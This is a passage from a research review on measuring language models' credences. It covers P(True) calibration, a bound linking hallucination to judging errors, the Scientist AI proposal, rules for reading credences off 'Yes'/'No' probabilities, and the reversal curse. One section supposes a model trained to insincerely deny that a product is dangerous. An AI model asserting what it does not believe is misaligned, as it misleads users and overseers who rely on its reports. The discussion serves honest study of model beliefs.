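| P(True) after seeing other candidate answers | 88.1% | 87.8% |

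When a question has six correct answers, agreement among samples falls even though accuracy rises, but P(True) barely changes. This is an advantage of judging each answer separately.

P(True) was much too high. On questions with one correct answer, it averaged 79.2%, while 48.0% of the answers were right. It was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.729 against 0.802 for agreement. Showing the model other candidate answers raised the AUROC to 0.760 but made the overconfidence worse. That version is also not an independent check on the class probability, because a model shown Jefferson twice in a list of five can use the repetition as evidence.

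Which method is better calibrated depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares self-judgment with length-normalized answer probabilities on ARC-Challenge. For the small model Phi-2, the calibration error was 0.064 or 0.080 with self-judgment, depending on the prompt, and 0.134 with answer probabilities. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the error was 0.275 with self-judgment and 0.119 with answer probabilities.

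Larger models were better at judging their own answers in the 2022 experiments, but *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic effect of size. It tested four open models and one frontier model on three sets of questions, and measured how well the models' confidence ranked their answers.

A credence should also respond to evidence, not to repetition. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested models in conversations where a later turn repeated the question, agreed with the answer or contradicted it. P(True) ranked correct answers well throughout and changed mainly after a contradiction. Stated confidence behaved differently, and in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it changed with the length of the conversation rather than with the evidence.

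### A bound on generated errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a connection between generating and judging. They divide the possible answers into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid answers. The judging task uses a mixture in which half the answers come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random with equal probability. The model's string probabilities serve as the judge: an answer counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

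rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of judging errors − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives to them.

The proof has one case for each kind of mistake the judge can make. If the judge accepts 10% of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they account for at least 10% of the model's output. If the judge rejects valid answers that make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on answers below the threshold. Each valid answer below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and errors must account for the rest of the probability below the threshold.

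A question about someone's birthday has one valid answer and 364 errors. If δ is 0.01 and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the model generates a wrong date at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.01 = 38.7% of the time. For questions with few possible errors, such as yes-or-no questions, |V|/|E| is large and the bound is weak.

The theorem does not apply to P(True), because it covers only judgments made by comparing a string's probability to a threshold. A model could give a wrong date too much probability when answering and still reject that date when asked whether it is correct. The theorem does imply that a calibrated base model will produce many errors if its string probabilities poorly separate valid answers from invalid ones. Asking the model whether each answer is correct may catch some of these errors.

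### Small models with nearly coherent beliefs

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), make the most optimistic case that training on text can produce coherent degrees of belief. They trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language about the order of 200 objects. Its sentences have forms such as "a R b" (a comes before b) and "a S b" (a comes after b). Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts for each model. Each author had consistent beliefs and wrote only what they believed, but they disagreed with one another on some points.

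To measure a degree of belief, the researchers hid the middle symbol and used the probability the model gave to R. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation added up to 1 from the start, but this is an easy test to pass, because the negation of "a R b" is "a S b", and R and S are alternatives for the same blank. A harder test is whether "a R b" and "b S a" get the same probability, since they express the same proposition in different words.

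After ordinary training, the models often violated the other rules. In some models, more than 15% of the transitivity checks failed. In these cases, the model gave high probability to a coming before b and to b coming before c, but too little to a coming before c. Betz and Richardson then had each model generate texts from the statements it gave the highest probability, and trained it on those texts for 300 steps. This reduced many of the violations, including those of transitivity and of the multiplication rule for probabilities.

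They also introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Models that kept training on their own texts came to believe the new sentence and changed related beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. Models trained on the new sentence alone accepted it too, but their other beliefs became badly inconsistent. The researchers describe the successful models as "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

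The artificial language has no ambiguity, no fiction and only two ways to express each proposition. Its writers never lie, so predicting what they write is close to predicting what is true. The experiment shows that a text predictor can become more coherent under these conditions, but not that ordinary training on human text has the same effect.

### Training on whether a statement is true

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not distinguish the truth from what humans say. A high P(True) for a popular misconception may only predict how people would answer a true/false quiz.

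Scientist AI, a design from the research organization LawZero, tries to separate the probability of a string from credence in the proposition it expresses during training. The idea goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called the Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts Scientist AI's aim of modelling the world accurately with the training of chat assistants to please users.

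Before training, a program would rewrite the data so that most sentences become records of who said what. If a character in a story says "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the rewritten data would state that the character said it. Only direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown would appear in the plain factual form. When the data record that someone wrote X, the system must treat "X is true" as one possible part of the explanation for why they wrote it.

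Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.50, and a certain writer would make it with probability 0.90 if it were true and 0.30 if it were false. The probability that the writer makes the claim is 0.60, the average of 0.90 and 0.30. Once the writer has made it, the probability that it is true is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If a second, independent writer of the same kind also made the claim, that probability would rise to 0.90. An ordinary language model is trained to estimate the probability of the text, while the Predictor would have to estimate both the probability of the text and the probability that the claim is true, and keep them separate.

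The training objective is supposed to be lowest when the Predictor's probabilities match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data and prior. It penalizes inconsistent probabilities. The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. Potash designed the tests of total probability to find out whether current models already give consistent answers without such training.

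Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do but do not provide a finished algorithm. Their formal claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. One objection is that, outside mathematics and science, almost all data record what people say, so the Predictor may not learn what the factual form means. They reply that a fact can explain many people's statements at once, so it is often a simpler explanation than a separate cause for each statement. They treat this as an assumption that experiments must test.

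Even a Predictor that matched the ideal reasoner could be wrong about the world if its data or prior were misleading, but its probabilities could still be credences. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network may contain beliefs it cannot express in sentences, and asking it whether a statement is true would not reveal them.

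## Rules for reading a credence off output probabilities

Anyone who treats the probability a model assigns to "Yes" as its credence relies on a bridge principle, a rule for inferring credences from output probabilities. Keeling and Street reject three such rules, but Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of the third.

Suppose a user asks a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model assigns probability 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to all other replies. Let A be the total probability of affirmative replies (0.60) and D the total probability of denials (0.20).

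| Bridge principle | Credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | P("Yes") | 0.50 |
| Additive | A | 0.60 |
| Normalised | A / (A + D) | 0.75 |

### Objections to the three rules

The simple principle does not count "Sure", although "Sure" affirms the statement just as "Yes" does. If the model replaced every "Sure" with "Yes", the figure would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 without any change in the model's view of Canberra.

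The additive principle corrects this, but its result depends on how often the model gives a reply that neither affirms nor denies the proposition, such as Keeling and Street's examples "triangle" and "Basingstoke". If A is the credence that Canberra is the capital, D should be the credence that it is not, and the two should add up to 1, but they add up to only 0.80. If half of all replies turned into refusals and the rest kept their proportions, A would fall to 0.30. The model would then seem to doubt that Canberra is the capital only because it refused more often.

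The normalised principle counts only affirmations and denials. It ignores "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the statement. But "probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure" do express attitudes, so the reason for counting "Yes" and "No" also applies to them. "Probably" cannot simply be counted as an affirmation, because someone who says that Canberra is probably the capital does not go as far as saying that it is.

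Leaving out "Probably" matters little in the example, since counting it as an affirmation gives 0.72/0.92 = 0.78 instead of 0.75. But suppose "Probably" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.02, "No" 0.06 and other replies 0.02. The normalised principle then gives 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, although the model nearly always replies that Canberra is probably the capital.

### Putting a number on "probably"

One possible repair is to translate hedges into numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches levels of confidence to phrases, using a meta-analysis of the numbers people attach to 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". If "Probably" stands for 0.70, "Yes" for 1 and "No" for 0, the average in the last example is

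(0.02 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.06 × 0) / 0.98 = 0.66,

which is far more sensible than 0.25.

Keeling and Street doubt that such a combination has a clear meaning. Output probabilities and words are separate scales of confidence, and there is no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The average above treats "Yes" as expressing certainty. The normalised principle instead assumes that a model with a credence of 0.70 says "Yes" 70% of the time, so a single "Yes" does not express certainty. A model with that credence that put its confidence into words would say "Probably" every time. The average is hard to interpret unless researchers know which way a model expresses its confidence.

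Philosophers also disagree about what a speaker reports with "probably". If a credence is a thought about how probable the evidence makes something, "probably" describes the credence directly. One objection is that people can know that their evidence strongly supports either a claim or its negation without knowing which. They may then be about 50% confident in the claim without thinking that its probability is near 50%. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view against this objection. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a 99% credence that Paris is in France is not a belief that the chance is 99%. On their view, a model that outputs "Probably" may be asserting a different proposition, one about probability.

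### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues call their proposal the Minimal Assent Connection. It takes the model's replies to "Is it the case that p?", where p is any statement, and defines the credence as

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, including whole phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. The result in the first example is again 0.75. For practical work they suggest using only "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. This approximation has to be checked against the full ratio for each model.

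They could have prevented stray replies by telling the model to answer only "yes" or "no", or by blocking all other tokens. They prefer not to because this changes the prompt or the model, and they want a definition that applies to any model as it is. Instead they exclude replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot discuss the issue, because these may have nothing to do with what the model believes. That is reasonable if the topic triggers the refusal. But if the model refuses because it is unsure, the few remaining answers may misrepresent its confidence.

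Hofweber and colleagues also leave out hedged replies. They regard it as a norm, which a model can follow or break, that a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is very high. If hedges helped to determine the credence, a test of whether a model follows this norm would partly compare the hedges with themselves. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first part as assent.

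This is a good argument for a measure that does not depend on hedges, but it does not show that the measure gives the right credence. The suggested reading does not work for "probably p", which contains no assertion of p. Leaving out hedges is not neutral either, because it has the same effect as dividing their probability between assent and dissent in the ratio of the plain answers. In the example where "Probably" has a probability of 0.90, three quarters of that would count as denial. The ratio is therefore a plausible measure only when hedged replies are rare.

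### Revealed belief

Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to revealed belief, the belief a model shows in its answers to questions. The definition does not cover models that have learned to lie. They define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, so describing a model's lie requires an account of its beliefs that does not depend on the text it produces. They are unsure whether such an account is possible.

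The restriction is openly stated, but it limits what the ratio can detect. If developers train a model to deny that a product is dangerous, the ratio assigns the model a low credence that the product is dangerous, even if the model avoids the product when making its own purchases. One purpose of measuring credences was to check whether models report their confidence honestly. The ratio can show that a model's hedges are inconsistent with its plain answers, but not that the plain answers are insincere.

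Other studies compare answers with a wider range of behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's hidden degree of belief from many responses to the same case, then uses it to predict the model's other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the inferred belief, and the inferred beliefs were less coherently related to the models' actions. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that models report in diagnosis problems with the actions they choose.

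Both studies concern probabilities that researchers asked for, not the ratio of "Yes" to "No", so they do not directly support the Minimal Assent Connection, but they suggest how to test it. If a ratio of 0.75 predicted a model's choices in other tasks better than the figures from rival rules did, that would be a reason to prefer the Minimal Assent Connection.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs gives a defeasible reason to ascribe them to language models. This argument could justify saying that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it does not help to choose between a credence of 0.60 and one of 0.75, because everyday talk about beliefs is seldom that precise.

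### A statement and its negation

The definition does not require the credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. If the ratio is 0.75 for "Canberra is the capital" and 0.45 for "Canberra is not the capital", the total is 1.20. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model's rationality, not a flaw in their definition. They hold that a rational believer assents to the negation exactly as strongly as it dissents from the statement, but that believers can be irrational.

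The definition rightly allows for incoherence. People have incoherent credences, and a rule that forced every total to be 1 would hide the same fault in models. But a total of 1.20 could also come from a poor measure applied to a coherent model, and the definition does not distinguish the two cases.

Some of the incoherence researchers have measured seems to come from the method of measurement, since Qwen's totals were too high under one of the two methods Li and colleagues compared and too low under the other.

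Researchers have blamed a similar failure on the method of measurement rather than on the model's beliefs. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes, which are small programs trained to detect from a model's internal states whether a statement is true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements like those in their training, which suggested that they had learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth. A ratio of output probabilities could have the same fault.

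Answers to negated questions can also be ambiguous. If a model replies "No" when asked whether Canberra is not the capital, the answer may mean that Canberra is the capital or that it is not. Hofweber and colleagues allow that what counts as assent could depend on the statement but see no plausible cases of this, though negated statements may be one.

### Whether predicting text aims at truth

The ratio exists for any language model, but it measures strength of belief only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally do not, even if their internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, whereas someone who imagines being a head chef makes no mistake. A base model's internal states serve to help predict text, so truth is useful to the model but is not the standard for those states. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the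 text better than a true one, the false picture would not be defective.

When people rate a model's answers in later training and reward truthful ones, truth becomes a further standard for its internal states, which can then be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting the model to the world through a camera could have the same effect, as could training it on text that developers chose because it was true, but not on text that merely happens to be true.

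The argument about base models may also rule out truth as the standard for human beliefs. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who survived and reproduced, and true beliefs helped them do so. If truth can become the standard for human beliefs this way, perhaps it can also become the standard for states that help to predict text. Still, Millière and Buckner also find next-token prediction, on the face of it, unsuited to giving internal states the function of representing the world. They cite Mollo and Millière (2025) for the view that training on human preferences can supply this function, because raters reward factual accuracy.

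Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the positive half of the argument. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. The argument shows that some post-trained models could have beliefs, but not that ordinary post-training is enough to produce them.

Even if it is enough, the ratio may not match the model's credence. On this account, post-trained models are the best candidates for having beliefs, but they also tend to concentrate their output probabilities on a single best response. A model with a credence of 0.70 that Canberra is the capital of Australia may therefore have a ratio of 1.

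### The argument from accuracy

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences. They use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better. The table compares the incoherent pair above with a coherent one.

| Credence in the statement | Credence in its negation | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
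|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The coherent pair scores better whether or not Canberra is the capital. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that scores better in every case, and that no coherent set has such a rival. A believer who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent, whatever the facts are.

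This is a strong argument about credences, but it applies to the ratio only if the ratio is the model's credence. Training that rewards true answers can favour a model whose ratios have a worse Brier score. Suppose the statement has a 0.70 chance of being true. A model that always affirms it and always denies its negation is right 70% of the time, whereas one that affirms it in 70% of its replies is right 58% of the time. But the expected Brier score, calculated from the ratios, is 0.60 for the first model and 0.42, which is better, for the second. Both models are coherent, so requiring coherence would not favour either one. The argument would apply to the ratios more directly if developers rewarded low Brier scores.

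It is also hard to tell whether a model follows such norms. A post-trained model that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may have learned faithfully from text that contradicts itself. To tell these apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on data with a known amount of contradiction. They report that a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training data in a companion study by Hase and colleagues (2024), and they take this as evidence that the norms have some effect. But a model that only predicted text would show the same pattern.

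The betting argument for coherence does not depend on whether models have beliefs, because anyone who bets on incoherent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites related tests by Tak and colleagues, in which models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice but did substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. On this view, a tool that people use to make decisions must be coherent.

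### Averaging over different phrasings

Keeling and Street raise another objection, which would apply even to a rule that dealt with hedges. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are equivalent questions, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. A rule that uses only one phrasing, as the Minimal Assent Connection does with "Is it the case that p?", favours that phrasing arbitrarily.

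An equal-weight average of the ratios from different phrasings depends on which phrasings someone lists. For example, if three phrasings give ratios of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the mean is 0.75. Adding two slight variants of the last one, each with a ratio of 0.90, raises the mean to 0.81.

Weighting each phrasing by how often people use it would avoid this. The weighted average would describe the model's average response to its users, but a common phrasing doesn't necessarily reveal the model's confidence better than a rare one. Researchers could also choose the weights so that the average best predicts known answers. The average would then partly reflect the researchers' knowledge, as the corrected probabilities do in Dixon's experiments.

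For ambiguous questions, the weights had a clear meaning because they expressed uncertainty about what the user meant. The researcher has no such uncertainty about phrasing, since they know which question the prompt contains. So Dixon treats the prompts in the main experiments as fixed settings and doesn't assign a probability distribution over them.

The best reason for averaging over phrasings is that it can reduce measurement error. If each phrasing gives the credence plus a random error, and the errors average zero, the mean over many phrasings approaches the credence. More stable phrasings should then get more weight. Keeling and Street accept that pooling answers to several phrasings might help, but ask for an independent reason to think the pooled figure would reflect the credence.

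Averaging across phrasings assumes that the errors are random, but some of the incoherence in Potash's tests persisted across wordings. A tendency to say "Yes" to every phrasing would also survive averaging. The result also depends on the scale used. The mean of 0.50 and 0.99 is 0.745, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.91. A theory of the errors would have to specify the scale on which they cancel out.

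If the probabilities vary widely across phrasings, the model may have no single credence in the proposition, and a range, such as 0.60 to 0.90, may be more accurate than one number.

Millière and Buckner, summarizing Keeling and Street's paper (*Inquiry*, 2025), call the problem of getting from tokens to propositions "intractable". In the 2024 preprint, Keeling and Street say only that it is at best unclear what the right principle would be. Their milder claim fits the evidence better, because the choice of principle sometimes hardly matters. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.95, "Sure" 0.02, "No" 0.02 and everything else 0.01, the three principles give 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. When different phrasings also give similar results, hedges and rewording are no longer serious objections, although the effects of temperature and post-training remain.

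## Two names for one thing, and facts learned in one direction

If a model has a credence in the proposition that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, its answers should reflect that credence whether a question starts with the director or with the film. Arguably, its answer about Mark Twain's birthplace also should not depend on whether the question calls him Samuel Clemens. Experiments have found that both kinds of rewording have large effects on models' answers, so what a model learns may stay tied to the strings it learned it from.

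### Facts learned in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". In their first experiment, they used GPT-4 to invent people and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on three sets of 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came first in one set and the description in another. The third set gave each fact in both orders, to help the models learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows how often the largest model (175 billion parameters) answered correctly when prompted with new phrasings.

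| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After a description, the right name had an average log probability no higher than that of a random name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, and none of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. Larger models, other training settings and a bigger dataset did not help.

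The same models reversed facts almost perfectly when the fact was in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes completed it in the other order 97% to 100% of the time. They could therefore make the inference, but not from a fact they had to retrieve from their weights.

The second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

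This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Post-training to protect people's privacy may also have made the model less likely to answer. But Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why training works in one direction

Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" raises the probability of the description given the name. Answering who directed the film depends on the probability of the name given the description, and the rules for probabilities of strings don't require that to rise too. Credences in the sentence and its reversal must be equal, however, because the two are true in the same possibilities.

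Berglund and colleagues suggest how this happens inside the network. A training step changes the weights to make the next words of that sentence more probable. This may add information about the film to the network's representation of Daphne Barrington. Adding her name to the representation of the film would not have helped to predict the sentence, so the training step does not favor that change.

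The failure also makes the model worse at predicting text. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" as well, so the second is more likely in a text that contains the first. An ideal text predictor would learn this pattern and apply it to new facts.

### Concepts and their names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to reverse facts if it does not have to deal with names. They first gave each person or relation its own single unit. The training data contained facts in both directions about one group of people and in only one direction about another, and the models had to supply the missing direction. The models' mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

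Next, each person got a two-token name, like a first and last name, and each token also appeared in other people's names. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0%. Wang and Sun propose two causes.

The first is inconsistency. The network represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name and in its upper layers when it is about to produce her name. Ordinary training does little to make the two representations match, so the network can't use facts it learned with Mary Stone as the answer when she is the subject of the question.

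The second is entanglement. The network computes the representations of different people with shared weights, so a change meant for one person also affects others. If a and b are two such representations, α and β are the activations that produce them, L is the loss and η is the size of the training step, then one step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended change to a. The second is the change intended for b, which affects a in proportion to the overlap between the activations. The overlap depends partly on how similar the names are.

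Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts representations of concepts instead of words. It learned to reverse many facts, but did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared part of a name. Adding a memory layer that in effect gives each name its own entry improved the results considerably. These findings fit both proposed causes, although the experiments used artificial names and the researchers had to specify where in the network the concepts were.

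The memory layer works because each person in the data has exactly one name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the layer would hinder learning where synonyms exist. If "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" had separate entries, a fact learned under one name would be harder to find under the other.

### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds trivial statements, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the training data without changing the network or the training objective. It proves that this can be enough for a one-layer network to overcome the reversal curse.

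In their model, a matrix of weights determines how strongly each name in the input supports each name in the output. Among the matrices that fit the training data equally well, training tends to select the one with the lowest nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size and complexity. A simplified version with one couple shows why the added statements help. The training data include the statement that Alice's husband is Bob, and x is the weight needed to name Bob's wife.

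| | Input "Alice" | Input "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Output "Alice" | i | x |
| Output "Bob" | 1 | i |

The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of the squared entries and D is the determinant.

- Without the identity statements, i = 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|. It is lowest at x = 0, so the model does not learn the reverse fact.
- With the identity statements, i = 1 and the norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²) for x between 0 and 1. It is lowest at x = 1, so the simplest matrix includes the reverse fact.

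The full proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The model therefore already encodes that the two relations are inverses, and only has to apply this to new couples.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly matched couples. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to nearly 50%, compared with about 0% without the identity statements. The result depended heavily on the details:

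- "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work for the person named first. The statement had to be "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and the method worked best when the data repeated each original fact six times.
- Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long.
- Part of the time, the model learned to copy the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.
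- Accuracy varied from 12% to 55% with the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small during training.

Ma and colleagues show that left-to-right training does not rule out learning the reverse of a fact. But a credence that Bob's wife is Catalina should not depend on how many tokens "Catalina" has.

### Models not trained from left to right

Other remedies give the model practice in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and reversed text in which names stayed intact. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. The paper attributes the reversal failure to word order rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

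The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. Masked diffusion models learn by restoring randomly hidden words from the words on both sides. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compares one such model, LLaDA, with two left-to-right models on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, the models had to supply the next or previous one.

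| Model | Previous line | Next line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 |

LLaDA had by far the smallest gap between the two directions, but mostly because it was much worse at supplying the next line. It beat the other models by only 4 to 8 percentage points at supplying the previous line.

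Practice at filling gaps does not fully explain why masked models reverse facts better. If the training sentence is "Alice's child is Bob", the model may have to restore "Alice" in a position before "Bob", but answering a question about Bob's parent means producing "Alice" after "Bob". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on the first task can help with the second. In a one-layer model, the support that "Bob" gives to "Alice" is the attention weight from the gap to "Bob", which depends on their positions, multiplied by how strongly "Bob" suggests "Alice", which does not depend on position. Training on one order raises the second number, which the model also uses for the other order.

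They trained one-layer models on pairs of symbols in one order only. In the reverse order, the masked models were right 34% to 56% of the time and the left-to-right models 0% of the time. Changing how the masked model encodes positions had a large effect, as the theory predicts. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 99.8% when positions affected only the attention scores, through an added distance-based term, and 11.5% when they also affected which prediction each token supported.

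Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether masked training makes a network store a fact once, for use in both directions. They trained BERT-Large, an older masked model, and a version of Gemma 3 4B that was given each text first with gaps and then in full. On held-out facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma answered 45.0%. When training never hid the person the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to 0%.

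The networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries. This seems to conflict with the shared number that Jeon and colleagues identified, but their proofs cover one layer, and a linear classifier can miss more complicated connections in a deep network.

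Whether the entries change together matters more to the question of belief than how many there are. Berglund and colleagues cite research by Meng and colleagues in which edits to facts inside a model did not carry over to the reverse direction. If someone came to believe that Tom Cruise had a different mother, we would expect them to also change their mind about who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

### Recognizing an answer without recalling it

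Newer models have a much smaller gap between the two directions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts.

The researchers then asked about the encoded facts without the passage. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of them when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed the order. Letting the model reason before answering shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

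Calderon and colleagues infer that models have learned the association in both directions but sometimes fail to recall it. A simpler explanation also fits the multiple-choice results. One of their examples is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from the band and retrieve the club, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning could help in a similar way if the model names possible bands and checks each one. The results show that the model has the fact, but it may have no direct link from the club to the band.

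This is another reason the class probability and P(True) can disagree. To give "Oasis" a high probability as an answer, the model has to recall the band from the name of the club. To judge the statement that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it can recall the fact from either name, because both are in the prompt. The class probability can then be close to 0 while P(True) is high. In that case, the class probability is low because the model failed to recall the band, not because it doubts the statement.

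The comparison with random names in Berglund and colleagues' first experiment has the same limitation. The program scored each name as a continuation of the description, so the model could not use the direction it had learned. A better test of belief would put the reversed statement in the prompt and ask the model whether it is true.

### The same fact under another name

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recall a fact when its subject is given a different name. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions that differ only in the name used for the subject. To avoid ambiguity, they removed alternative names that were also the main label of something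 else.

In a preliminary test on another set of questions, Pythia 12B, an open base model, got one question of a pair right and the other wrong in 23.7% of cases. For example, it correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, an actor. The model sometimes did better with the less official name. It gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly answered soccer for Pepillo II, the same man.

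All 13 models in the main experiment, including GPT-4o mini, gave some inconsistent answers. Differences in spelling, accents or punctuation, such as "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", caused the least inconsistency. Pseudonyms, other alternative names and abbreviations caused more, and initialisms were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent.

To test whether models learn each name separately, the researchers compared accuracy with how often each name appeared in the training text. Accuracy was higher for common names. Among equally common names, it also tended to be higher when the person or thing appeared more often under all its names combined. This suggests that facts learned under one name are partly available under others.

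Transfer between languages is less clear. Berglund and colleagues describe a finding by Grosse and colleagues that, for translation from English into Mandarin, training texts with the English first influenced the translations far more than texts with the Mandarin first. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) gives anecdotal evidence that keeping the English title of a book or film helped models retrieve facts in Czech and Croatian but not in Ukrainian. Neither result shows whether a fact learned in one language is available in another. A direct test would teach a model an invented fact only in German and then ask about it in English.

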